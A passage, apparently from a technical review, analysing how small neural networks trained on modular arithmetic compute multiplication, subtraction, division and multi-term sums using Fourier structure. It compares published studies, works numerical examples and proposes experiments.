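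A single neuron doesn't carry χ, however. It carries a real wave, and the additive spectrum of a real wave is uneven. Only the cosine and sine of the logarithm together give a flat one. For p = 7, logarithms to base 3 and k = 2, the additive coefficients are:

| Additive frequency j | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the logarithm | 2.37 | −0.17 | −2.20 |
| Sine of the logarithm | −1.18 | 2.64 | −1.47 |
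| Combined strength | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

Every entry in the last row is √7. An embedding can hold both waves in separate directions, and Furuta and colleagues measured strengths over all its dimensions together, so their measurements would match the last row. A weaker rule holds for an individual neuron. A wave in the logarithm can have at most 4/(p−1) of its energy at any one additive frequency, which is 3.6% at p = 113, so looking for peaks in the additive spectrum is unlikely to reveal it.

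Nguyen's additive basis has a slightly wrong period, 112 (the number of rows) instead of 113, and the Gauss-sum result is exact only for 113. The comparison still holds, because a true additive wave read with the wrong period would leak into neighbouring frequencies but still show up as a tall peak.

The cosine bias depends on how the embedding responds to a change of sign. Since −1 is g to the power (p−1)/2, log(−x) = log x + (p−1)/2, and changing the sign of x shifts a wave f of frequency k in log x by k half-turns. If k is even, f(−x) = f(x), so f contains only cosines in the additive basis, because the sine terms for x and −x cancel. If k is odd, f(−x) = −f(x), and only sines are left. An embedding whose even frequencies outweigh its odd ones therefore has a cosine bias at every additive frequency. This explanation and the estimates that follow are deductions, not published results.

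Three of Nguyen's four key frequencies are even. If all four were equally strong, the sines would be 1/√3 times as strong as the cosines at every additive frequency, so the FCR would be 0.58. Nguyen merged sines and cosines before reporting the spectrum, so the reported spectrum can't be used to check this. Some sines must remain, because with only even frequencies x and −x would have the same vector, and the network would give the same answer for 2 × 3 and 2 × (−3).

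It is less clear why even frequencies dominate. About half of all frequencies are odd, and a network that used mostly odd ones would show a sine bias. Furuta and colleagues report the cosine bias at p = 97, averaged over three seeds, and the same trends at p = 59 and p = 113. They included the number 0, which can contribute to the cosine bias because an unusual vector at x = 0 adds to every cosine and to no sine. But the effect is small. In a network with as many odd frequencies as even ones, the vector for 0 would have to lie about seven times as far from the average as a typical vector to bring the FCR down to 0.7. One could test whether 0 explains the bias by dropping its row from these embeddings and listing the logarithmic frequencies of the remaining rows.

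### Scoring with four frequencies

According to Nguyen, the network multiplies the way Nanda and colleagues' transformer adds, but with logarithms in place of the numbers. Each candidate answer's score is a weighted sum of cos(2πkd/112) over the key frequencies k, where d is the distance between the candidate's logarithm and that of the right answer.

Suppose the four weights are equal and the task is 5 × 7 = 35 modulo 113. Some of the scores are:

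| Candidate | Distance d | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 47 | k = 56 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (right answer) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | **4.00** |
| 89 (9 × 35) | 2 | 0.975 | 0.623 | 0.532 | 1.000 | 3.13 |
| 78 (−35) | 56 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 105 (3 × 35) | 1 | 0.994 | 0.901 | −0.875 | −1.000 | 0.02 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are two steps away in the logarithm, at 9 times the right answer and at the right answer divided by 9. With equal weights they score 3.13, which is 78% of the top score, so they come closer than Nguyen suggests in writing that interference keeps every wrong answer from approaching the right one. A residue only one step away scores far lower, mainly because the frequency-56 term is 1 at even distances and −1 at odd ones. (In the embedding, this frequency encodes whether a number is a square modulo 113.) The gap between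 the top score and the runner-up is enough for a correct prediction, since the network can widen it by scaling up all its scores.

Frequency 47 is the only odd one, so it alone separates an answer from its negative. This suggests an experiment that Nguyen does not report, which is to delete frequency 47 from the scores. The candidates 35 and 78 would then tie at 3, and every other candidate would score lower. If the account is right, accuracy should drop to about half, and nearly all the errors should be the negative of the right answer. A network that contained these waves but computed its answers another way would not be expected to make this pattern of errors.

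### Gaps in the evidence

Nguyen reports no ablations, whereas the account of Nanda and colleagues is convincing in large part because they deleted single frequencies. Nguyen's evidence consists of spectra and of neurons that match a predicted pattern. The neurons are the stronger evidence because their tuning shows that the waves reach the layer where the two inputs meet. An embedding can be periodic without the later layers using it.

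A network can also work without Fourier structure in its embedding. Furuta and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values, and their transformers still grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication. In these networks, the Fourier pattern appeared in the output weights. So an embedding spectrum that is flat in both bases doesn't rule out a Fourier mechanism later in the network.

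The networks trained from about 20% of the seeds did not show the mechanism, and Nguyen doesn't say whether they failed to generalise, had not finished training or learned to multiply another way. The last possibility would matter most, because it would mean that using the logarithm is only one of the solutions that training finds.

Nguyen also misdescribes earlier work, saying that Furuta and colleagues and Doshi and colleagues both missed the sparse structure because they used the additive transform. This is true of Furuta and colleagues, but Doshi and colleagues computed their spectra in logarithmic order. Their formula is denser than Nguyen's transformer because each neuron has a single logarithmic frequency and the neurons together cover all of them, while the transformer uses only four. Gromov's formula for addition and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues differ in the same way.

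Nguyen's own contribution is to compare analyses of the same ReLU transformer in both bases. This comparison makes a mismatch of basis by far the most likely explanation of the 2024 result, although the networks Nguyen examined were trained on data without 0 and were not the ones Furuta and colleagues had trained.

### How much structure a wrong order still shows

If the right order reveals structure, a wrong order is a natural control. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) examined how such controls behave in 60 two-layer transformers trained on multiplication, 20 for each of the primes 59, 97 and 113.

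For each hidden neuron in the first layer, Sivasankar averages the activity over all input pairs with the same nonzero product, which gives a list of one number per product, and finds the strongest frequency in that list. The score is the share of neurons whose strongest frequency is the most common one, rescaled so that chance is about 0 and full agreement is 1. Sivasankar computes this score with the lists in logarithmic order, in numerical order and in 20 random orders, changing nothing else.

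The logarithmic reading reached a score of 0.5 before the other two readings in all 60 networks, and in 59 when the score also had to stay there for 500 training steps. Part of this lead comes from using a fixed threshold, because untrained networks already score higher in logarithmic order. At p = 97, their 95th percentile is 0.24 in logarithmic order and 0.05 in numerical order. Sivasankar therefore also tested which reading first rose a set amount above its own untrained level. The logarithmic reading still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime.

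The wrong orders also produced substantial scores, though. To calibrate the measure, Sivasankar built an artificial layer at p = 97 in which every neuron has the same logarithmic frequency and a random phase. The layer scores 1.00 in logarithmic order, but its median score is still 0.35 in numerical order and 0.40 in random orders, with values up to 0.57. This happens because every neuron is a mixture of the same two lists, the cosine and the sine of the logarithm. Shuffling the answers makes both lists irregular, but every neuron is still a mixture of the two, so many neurons end up with the same strongest frequency.

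So a perfectly organised layer can score 0.4 in a wrong order, and that score is not evidence of partial organisation. At p = 59, the score in numerical order crossed the threshold before grokking in 9 of 20 networks, but stayed past it in only one. A wrong order affects some measures more than others. Counting the strongest frequency in each neuron is lenient, because that frequency may hold very little of the neuron's energy. Nguyen's 85% rule is strict, and no neuron passed it in the additive basis.

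Sivasankar repeated the comparison on six other finite groups. For five of them, the order in which the dataset listed the elements gave the right basis or one close to it, so using that order as the wrong-basis control would suggest that the choice of basis makes no difference.

Small errors in the measure can also hide structure. If a wave's two entries in the complex transform, k and −k, count as separate frequencies, rounding errors decide which one each neuron is assigned to, and neurons that in fact agree are split between the two. In one synthetic layer with perfect agreement, this lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.52. The paper's first version also took the late signal on multiplication as a sign that early synchronisation was peculiar to addition, a claim Sivasankar later withdrew. That comparison had averaged the activity over pairs with the same sum, but the answer to a multiplication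 task depends on the product.

The results are weak evidence about what drives generalisation. At p = 59 and 97, the logarithmic structure usually became visible after memorisation and before grokking, but at p = 113 this happened in only 12 of 20 networks. Memorisation also came before grokking in every network that grokked, so a signal that precedes grokking doesn't necessarily reflect the mechanism. The layer may not carry out the main computation. In one earlier network trained on addition, removing it lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. Sivasankar did not repeat this test for multiplication and makes no causal claim.

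To follow training without choosing an order, Mallinar and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between the feature matrix at each stage and the same model's final feature matrix. Permuting the rows and columns of both matrices leaves the similarity unchanged, so the measure works for multiplication without logarithms. Like the stripes, the similarity increased gradually. The measure requires a finished model, and it can show that features are approaching their final form but not what that form is.

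### Composite moduli: a different order for each class

With a composite modulus, no single ordering of the residues works, because some residues have no reciprocal. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the full multiplication table, including zeros, for several moduli. Its main case is 165 = 3 × 5 × 11.

They sort the residues into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the residues that share the factor 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. None of them has a reciprocal modulo 15, but the product of any two is also in the class. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as the 1 of this class, and 3 and 12 are reciprocals within it because 3 × 12 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. Each class therefore has its own logarithms and its own waves. These four residues are all 0 modulo 3 and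 nonzero modulo 5, so a logarithm modulo 5 is enough to describe them.

Chen and colleagues propose that the network first determines the class of the product and then scores the candidates in that class. For a candidate c, it multiplies a, b and the local reciprocal of c, and the score is highest when the result is the local 1. Their measurements for the five larger classes modulo 165 are:

| Common divisor with 165 | Residues in class | Key frequencies | Share of embedding variance | Share of score variance |
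|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |

The fourth column gives the variance that the key frequencies explain after reordering, and the last column how well waves at these frequencies reproduce the network's scores. The first row is the most informative. Eight of 79 frequencies would hold about 10% of the variance in a random embedding, and here they hold 97%. In the smaller classes the comparison means less, since four of seven frequencies would hold more than half of it by chance. (The totals count k and −k separately, so eight frequencies may amount to only about four waves.)

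The scores show the opposite, with the weakest fit in the largest class. Waves explain 71% of the variance there, compared with 95% in the adding network of Nanda and colleagues. Chen and colleagues suggest that nonlinear distortions or class-specific corrections account for the rest. The fit also covers only candidates in the correct class, so it can't show how the network finds that class. Chen and colleagues point to the attention layer for this step. One head's pattern follows the boundaries between classes, while the other three heads show finer periodic patterns within classes.

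They describe their evidence as correlational and have not yet removed or altered any component to test its effect. Their account also requires a modulus that is not divisible by any square greater than 1. Modulo 4, the number 2 is alone in its class, and 2 × 2 = 0 falls outside it, so the class has no local 1 and no logarithm.

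## Subtraction and division: why the order of the inputs matters

Subtracting b modulo p is the same as adding −b, so relabelling the second input turns subtraction into addition. Modulo 7, this means swapping 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. Multiplication becomes addition when both inputs are replaced by their logarithms. A network learning subtraction has to negate the second input but not the first, which is harder if it looks up both in one embedding table.

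### Changing one sign

With w = 2πk/p, the angle-difference identities are

cos(w(a−b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a−b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) − cos(wa)sin(wb).

The trigonometric identities for subtraction contain the same four products as those for addition, and only the sign of the second term differs. The last step is the same as for addition. Each candidate c gets the score cos(w(a−b−c)), which is highest when c = a−b.

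If each input has its own weights, as in Gromov's network, an addition network will subtract once the second list of weights is reversed, so that the weight for b moves to −b. Doshi and colleagues' formula for sums with coefficients covers subtraction when the second coefficient is −1. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that a ReLU network with similar cosine weights adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider, so the same reversal works with ReLU.

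In such a network, subtraction should therefore need as much data and as many training steps as addition, on average over runs. (This and the other predictions in this section are deductions unless a source is named.) If all waves are written with positive frequencies, the output phase in a subtraction network is φ₁ − φ₂, not φ₁ + φ₂. Repeating Gromov's histogram of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ on a subtraction network would therefore give a flat result, and someone could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the addition mechanism.

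### A network that cannot tell a from b

Suppose instead that both inputs share one embedding table and the hidden layer receives only the sum of the two vectors, as in the network that He and colleagues analysed for addition. Swapping a and b leaves the sum unchanged, so the network has to give the same answer for a−b and b−a. For odd p, the correct answers are equal only when a = b, so modulo 97 the network can get at most 50.5% of all pairs right.

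A network that ignores input order can't memorise the whole training set for subtraction. At a training fraction of 0.3, about 30% of training pairs also appear in the training set with their inputs swapped. The network gives the same output for both orders, so it can get only one of the two right, and training accuracy can't exceed about 85%. If training accuracy on subtraction stalls there, the architecture probably ignores order.

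An order-blind network can still do half of the computation. The cosine of w(a−b) stays the same when a and b trade places, while the sine changes sign, so only the sine requires knowing which input came first. For 5 − 4 = 1 modulo 7, with all three frequencies, the two parts of the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine part | −0.50 | 1.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.25 |
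| Sine part | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.75 |
| Total | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The cosines narrow the answer down to 1 or 6, which is to say 5−4 or 4−5, and the sines decide between them.

### Order without positional embeddings

Most transformers add a learned vector for each position, which lets them treat the two inputs differently. Furuta and colleagues left these vectors out, and their transformers still learned subtraction. This works because the input is a, then a symbol for the operation, then b, and the researchers read the scores for the answer from the last position, which is b's.

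The vector at that position is the embedding of b plus the output of attention. If attention spreads evenly over the three symbols, its output is the sum of the embeddings of a and b (plus a constant for the operation), multiplied by a matrix. If this matrix writes into dimensions that the embedding leaves unused, the neurons receive the sum and b in separate dimensions and can recover a by subtraction. Each neuron can then weight a and b independently, as the construction with separate weights requires. A 128-dimensional embedding has plenty of room for this, since it needs only two dimensions for each of a handful of frequencies. The architecture can therefore subtract, but this does not show that trained networks do it this way.

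The causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones, has no effect here because the last position can attend to everything and a one-layer network uses only that position's output. In a deeper network the mask would help, because the middle position can attend to a but not b. If Furuta and colleagues had instead read the answer from a final equals sign, still without positional embeddings, their one-layer model could not have learned subtraction.

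### The cosine bias

Furuta and colleagues found that at p = 97, the embeddings for subtraction resembled those for addition, with a few strong frequencies. But the neuron-logit map differed from the one for addition. Its cosine components were stronger than its sine components, and the logits also showed a cosine bias. Furuta and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may represent the fact that a−b differs from b−a. They also suggest that the network may use a quite different algorithm for subtraction than for addition, partly because frozen subtraction networks failed to transfer to other tasks.

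The algebra doesn't support the first suggestion. Cosines in c give c and −c the same score, so the cosine part of the neuron-logit map cannot distinguish a−b from b−a. A network with a cosine bias puts more weight on narrowing the answer to these two candidates than on choosing between them. It can still be accurate, because a few sine components are enough to break the tie.

Input order offers a simpler explanation, and it also predicts where the bias can appear. With a shared embedding, adding the same number s to both inputs of an addition moves the answer by 2s. Because the residues are arbitrary symbols, training works the same way on the shifted task as on the original, and no answer is special. Cosines and sines should therefore be equally strong over many runs, in both the embedding and the output weights. In subtraction, the same shift leaves the answer unchanged, since (a+s) −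 (b+s) = a−b. No input is special here either, but the answer 0 is, because it occurs exactly when the inputs are equal. A systematic bias can therefore appear in the output weights but not in the embedding, which is the pattern that Furuta and colleagues report. The bias is towards cosines, which makes sense if the half of the computation that ignores input order is easier to learn, though nobody seems to have tested this.

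Results from joint training also favour the simpler explanation. When Furuta and colleagues trained one network on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, the waves in the logits had the same pattern of strengths for addition and subtraction. One would expect this if the two operations use the same products with different signs, because the strength of a wave doesn't depend on its sign.

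Their ablations are harder to explain. They split the logits into key frequencies, other frequencies and a remainder that no frequency accounts for, and measured the loss with only some of these parts:

| Parts kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000010 | 0.00000013 |
| Key frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.56 |
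| Key frequencies and remainder | 0.00000010 | 0.0000053 |
| Other frequencies and remainder | 5.4 | 21.9 |

Furuta and colleagues conclude that subtraction networks hold useful information to some degree across all frequencies, and even in the remainder. Removing the non-key frequencies leaves the loss tiny, but removing the remainder raises it to 0.56. So the remainder is the main thing left to explain, and an account of subtraction that covers only the key frequencies is incomplete.

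The loss of 0.71 is close to ln 2, or 0.69, which is the loss of a network that has narrowed the answer down to two equally likely candidates. Perhaps the key frequencies, as measured here, identify the pair a−b and b−a, and the rest contains the information about order. The match could easily be a coincidence, since an average loss of 0.7 can arise in many ways. To check, one could keep only the key frequencies and count how many of the wrong answers are b−a.

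Two other experiments would test the input-order explanation more directly. One is to train the same transformer with a separate embedding table for each input, which should remove the systematic cosine bias. The other is to delete the sine components of the logits in a trained subtraction network. If the network uses the addition mechanism, its accuracy should then fall to about half, and nearly every wrong answer should be the negative of the right one.

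### How much data subtraction needs

For addition, a network that ignores input order can use each training pair (a, b) to answer (b, a) as well. When the training set contains 30% of all pairs (r = 0.3), the chance that it includes at least one of (a, b) and (b, a) is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so it covers about 51% of the distinct problems. For subtraction, the answer to (b, a) also determines the answer to (a, b), but the network first has to learn that swapping the inputs changes the sign.

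This also makes test accuracies harder to interpret. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) distinguish memorisation that gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer from memorisation that doesn't. A network that memorises in the first way, trained on 30% of the addition table, would get about 30% of the test pairs right without having learned to add. Putting both orders of each pair in the same set, either training or test, avoids the problem.

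Power and colleagues compared how much training data networks need to learn several operations modulo 97. They trained three networks for each operation and training fraction, with a limit of 100,000 steps. Symmetric operations such as x+y and xy tended to need less data than related asymmetric ones such as x−y and x/y. The researchers believe this may depend partly on the architecture, because a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring its positional embedding. If they are right, the difference should disappear in networks with separate weights for each input.

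There are few later measurements. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers with positional embeddings on half of all pairs modulo 97. Test accuracy reached 90% after about 2,900 steps for addition, 3,400 for subtraction and 2,600 for multiplication. This ranking fits the finding of Power and colleagues, but the figures are averages over three runs, and they measure speed at one training fraction rather than the minimum amount of data needed. Furuta and colleagues report that all three operations grokked at r = 0.3, the lowest fraction they compared, so their results can't show a difference in the minimum either.

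Experiments on addition give some support to the idea that swapped pairs matter:

- *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) describes networks that learned addition modulo 53 from pairs with the larger number first, so that no pair had a twin. Trained on half of these pairs, they reached at most 85% test accuracy. Raising the modulus to 75, which restored the original number of pairs, helped a lot but did not bring accuracy to 100%. Twins may not be the whole reason, because the restriction also leaves some numbers with very few examples. The number 1, for instance, comes first in only one pair.
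- *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports that adding the twin of every training pair speeds up grokking. At r = 0.3 this would raise the share of the table used for training to 51%, so some of the gain may simply come from having more data.
- Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, avoided adding new answers. They penalised differences between the logits for a+b and b+a, and this also made learning faster.

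Tan and Huang also found that, under standard training, addition networks did not consistently give the same answer for a+b and b+a until they grokked, even on the training data. So any advantage of commutative operations probably comes from the solution the networks learn when they generalise, rather than from how they memorise.

Varma and colleagues describe a method that could measure the difference. They train a network on the full table, continue training it on a smaller subset, and look for the subset size at which test accuracy collapses. For addition modulo 113, this method gave about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to do as well. The amount of data needed therefore depends on where training starts, so a comparison of addition and subtraction has to use the same procedure for both.

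### Division

Division is subtraction of logarithms. For example, modulo 7, the base-3 logarithm of 6 is 3 and that of 4 is 4. The difference is 3 − 4 = −1, which is 5 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 5 is 5. So 6/4 = 5 modulo 7, which is correct because 5 × 4 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

Division modulo p among nonzero numbers is therefore the same task as subtraction modulo p−1 with the numbers relabeled. Power and colleagues pointed this out, and found that x−y and x/y needed about the same amount of data. Doshi and colleagues give an explicit formula for weights that compute products of powers, and it covers division when the second input has an exponent of −1. This exponent reverses the second list of weights when they are arranged in logarithmic order.

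Zero is a different special case in each position. Zero divided by any nonzero number is 0. One extra neuron can handle this case, as in multiplication. Dividing by zero has no answer, so Power and colleagues left those pairs out. At p = 97 this leaves 9,312 pairs, and every answer, including 0, occurs 96 times. A network that divides nonzero numbers perfectly but fails whenever the first input is 0 would score 99.0%.

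This choice can be hard to see in code. Programs commonly compute the reciprocal of b modulo a prime p by raising b to the power p−2, which gives 0 when b is 0. A dataset built with this formula on all pairs contains 97 extra examples with the answer 0, and the task becomes multiplication with the second input renamed, even when that input is 0. Furuta and colleagues left division out of their study because it requires distinguishing between cases.

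Power and colleagues also tried a mixed operation, x/y for odd y and x−y for even y, and found that networks could generalise on it. Here x has to be replaced by its logarithm when y is odd but not when y is even, so a network can generalise even when no single relabelling of x works for every y.

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to reverse-engineer a network trained on subtraction or division. Nguyen and Chen and colleagues analysed multiplication. Xu included subtraction but studied how the weights changed during training, not the algorithm they implement. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on division and measured how long they took to learn. Small models generalised without delay, so a division network need not grok to be available for reverse-engineering. Larger models memorised first and then grokked. The change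 came at roughly the size at which a model could fit random answers as fast as it could learn to divide. For the moduli 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

The analysis would start by putting the numbers in logarithmic order. Swapping the inputs of a division turns the answer into its reciprocal, so a shared embedding should produce the same kind of cosine bias as in subtraction, but in the multiplicative Fourier basis. Deleting the sines of the logarithm from the logits should then make the network confuse each answer with its reciprocal.

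## Sums with coefficients and with many terms

Subtraction is a sum in which b has the coefficient −1. Other coefficients work in a similar way. Doubling every residue modulo an odd prime only changes their order, so 2a+b is addition with the first input relabelled. As with subtraction, a network with separate weights for each input should therefore learn it as easily as a+b. (This is a deduction, as are the other predictions in this section that name no source.)

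The coefficient does change the weights. If a neuron's weights for b have frequency k, its weights for a have frequency 2k, since doubling a has the same effect on a wave as doubling its frequency. A frequency f above p/2 appears in the spectrum as p − f, so at p = 7 a neuron with k = 2 has frequency 2 for b and 3 for a. Anyone who expects one frequency per neuron could mistake the two frequencies for evidence of a different mechanism.

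### Coefficients and a shared embedding

If both inputs use the same embedding table, the table has to hold frequency 2k for a and frequency k for b. A network that scores its answers with m frequencies then needs between m+1 and 2m frequencies in the table. It needs only m+1 if its frequencies form a chain in which each is double the one before. The exception is a chain that returns to its start, which needs no extra frequency, but at p = 97 such a chain takes up 24 of the 48 frequencies. The network could also store only k and double it later, using cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, but it would have to multiply three waves instead of two.

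Results from Furuta and colleagues' transformers, which use one embedding table for both inputs, are consistent with this. The transformers learned addition and subtraction at a training fraction of 0.3, but when trained from scratch they grokked 2a±b and 2a±3b only at 0.4 to 0.5. Input order alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because subtraction depends on order too. The extra frequencies might explain it, but this is untested. If they do, 2a+b should need the same training fraction as subtraction when each input has its own table, and the embedding of a network trained on 2a+b should contain pairs of frequencies k and 2k.

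A network with separate weights in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* comes close to such a test. Doshi and colleagues report that it learned (2a+3b)⁴ modulo 97 perfectly, but it trained on half of all pairs, and at that fraction the shared-table transformers can also learn 2a+3b.

### Weights for many terms

Doshi and colleagues also extended Gromov's two-term weights to sums of S terms, c₁n₁ + … + c_S·n_S. For a neuron with frequency k and random phases φ₁ to φ_S, set

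θₛ = 2πk·cₛnₛ/p + φₛ, C = 2πkq/p + φ₁ + … + φ_S.

The neuron's weight for input s is A·cos θₛ and its weight to answer q is A·cos C. The activation raises the sum of the input weights to the power S. The wanted wave then emerges in three steps:

1. Multiply out (cos θ₁ + … + cos θ_S)^S. The product that contains every cosine exactly once appears S! times.
2. Such a product is the average of the 2^(S−1) waves cos(θ₁ ± θ₂ ± … ± θ_S), so the wave with only plus signs has strength S!/2^(S−1).
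3. Multiplying by cos C splits this wave into two halves. One half is cos(θ₁ + … + θ_S − C), in which all the phases cancel. Its strength is S!/2^S, and it peaks at the right answer in every neuron.

To make the output 1 at the right answer with N neurons, Doshi and colleagues set A^(S+1) = 2^S/(N·S!).

All the other waves keep a random phase and have to cancel across neurons. Doshi and colleagues explain the width requirement by the number of these waves, which grows exponentially with S, but their strength matters too. At the right answer, the wanted waves add up to N·S!/2^S. The unwanted ones add up to about √N·R, where R is their typical combined size in one neuron (the root mean square over random phases). The signal therefore exceeds the noise only when N is larger than (R·2^S/S!)². These values follow from the formula and are not published figures:

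| Terms S | Strength of the wanted wave | Waves per neuron | Width at which signal equals noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 44 | 25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 225 | 165 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1,182 | 1,119 |
| 6 | 11.25 | 6,321 | 7,885 |

Each extra term strengthens the wanted wave but increases the noise more, so the required width grows by a factor of six or seven. A usable network must be even wider, because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong one. At p = 23, reaching 99% accuracy takes roughly 20 times the width in the last column.

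Doshi and colleagues put these weights into real networks at p = 23 and tested them on 10,000 random inputs. Wide enough networks reached 100% accuracy, and the width they needed rose roughly exponentially with the number of terms. The plotted accuracies are the best of ten random draws, so a typical draw would need somewhat more neurons.

They also trained a network of width 5,000 on four-term sums modulo 11, using half of the 14,641 possible inputs. The network grokked, its inverse participation ratio rose steadily, and its neurons ended up periodic. The increase in the ratio is less striking than it would be for a larger modulus, because there are only five frequencies at p = 11 and random weights already have a ratio of about a third, compared with about 0.04 at p = 97. The network was also wide enough for the formula to work with random phases, since the signal would be about 5.5 times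 the noise, so this experiment can't establish whether training finds weights that need fewer neurons.

### Maximum-margin solutions

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, asked which weights give a network the largest margin, rather than just which weights work. The margin is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the input where this gap is smallest. Scaling up the weights would increase the margin without limit, so the comparison holds a measure of their total size fixed.

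For a network with one hidden layer and the same power activation, Li and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution has the structure of Doshi and colleagues' formula, given at least 2^(2S−2)·(p−1) neurons. Each neuron has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. When regularisation is weak, the weights that minimise the training loss approach the maximum margin. But the theorem assumes training on all possible inputs and one particular measure of weight size, and it doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches this minimum.

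The number of neurons comes from an explicit construction. Expanding the cosine of the sum minus the candidate answer gives 2^S products of sines and cosines. Each product takes 2^(S−1) neurons, whose signs are chosen so that everything else cancels exactly. Repeating this for (p−1)/2 frequencies gives the total, which quadruples with each extra term. Random phases need a larger factor because they cancel only on average. In their discussion, Li and colleagues treat the exponential number as a requirement, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient, and they acknowledge that the bound may not be tight.

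They trained networks of exactly this width: 1,536 neurons for three terms modulo 97, 2,944 for four terms modulo 47 and 5,632 for five terms modulo 23. Nearly all the neurons had a single frequency, and they were spread almost evenly over the frequencies. These results are stronger evidence for the wave structure than the network modulo 11, because more frequencies were possible, but they don't show how narrow a network could be.

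In one-layer transformers trained on three to five terms, Li and colleagues found two-dimensional waves in the matrices that determine attention. The attention scores are therefore periodic in the numbers, but that alone doesn't show how the network computes its answer.

They also trained two-layer transformers on two to five terms and found that grokking became weaker as the number of terms increased. Their explanation is that a more complicated function forces the network to learn features earlier. However, they reduced the modulus as they added terms, to keep the datasets at a similar size, and this creates another possible cause. As with swapped pairs in two-term addition, a network that ignores order can answer any test input that reorders a training input, and such inputs are far more common when there are more terms. With half of the inputs used for training, their expected shares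 are:

| Terms | Modulus | Possible inputs | Test inputs that reorder a training input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 9,409 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 31 | 29,791 | 94.7% |
| 4 | 11 | 14,641 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 99.6% |

With four or five terms, a network could reach almost perfect test accuracy by memorising sums and ignoring the order of their terms. The gap between training and test accuracy would then shrink without any change in how the network learns to add. As with pairs, keeping all orderings of the same terms on the same side of the train-test split would rule this out.

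### Whether the width has to grow exponentially

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, find that two-layer networks with a polynomial activation need a width on the order of 2^S to learn such sums perfectly. Depth avoids the need for this width, because a recurrent network can add one term at a time and a deep network can add neighbouring pairs in parallel, which takes seven rounds for 128 terms. Marchetti and colleagues construct these solutions by hand, which leaves open whether training finds them.

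A sine activation also removes it. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that with this activation and the same weights for every position, two hidden neurons are enough for any fixed number of terms S. The first neuron can give each number x the weight 2πx/p, so that it outputs the sine of the total angle. Adding π/(2S) to each weight in the second neuron shifts its total by a quarter turn and gives the cosine. The output weights can then score each candidate by its distance from the right answer, as in ordinary modular addition.

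For ReLU without biases, Huang and Li prove that the width must be at least (S−p)/(p+2). This bound grows only linearly in S, and for 128 terms modulo 97 it is below 1, so it excludes no width. Linear width is also sufficient. If each number's weight is the number itself, a neuron receives the ordinary sum, which passes a multiple of p at most S−1 times. Two ReLU neurons can subtract p each time. The exponential width therefore comes from the power activation rather than the task, and a ReLU network can add many terms without using waves.

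The ReLU solution works for only one length. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a constant multiplies every score by the same constant, so the network gives the same answer for three copies of the number 1 as for four. In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond the lengths they were trained on, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance.

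### Sums of up to 128 terms

Longer sums matter in cryptography, where some attacks train a network to predict sums of many secretly chosen numbers. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) report in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* that the previous record was six terms. They trained four-layer transformers to add as many as 128 terms modulo primes up to 974,269.

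Saxena and colleagues' main change was to include training examples with many zeros, so the model could learn short sums before long ones. With uniformly random inputs, accuracy stayed near chance. They also added a loss term that keeps the predicted point away from the centre of the circle, but this made almost no difference for sums of 16 or 32 terms.

In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) keep the inputs uniformly random but change 10 to 40% of the targets to the sum modulo a multiple of p, typically 4p to 9p. The sum then wraps around less often, which they believe makes the task easier.

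| Work | Terms | Modulus | Accuracy | An answer counts as right if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
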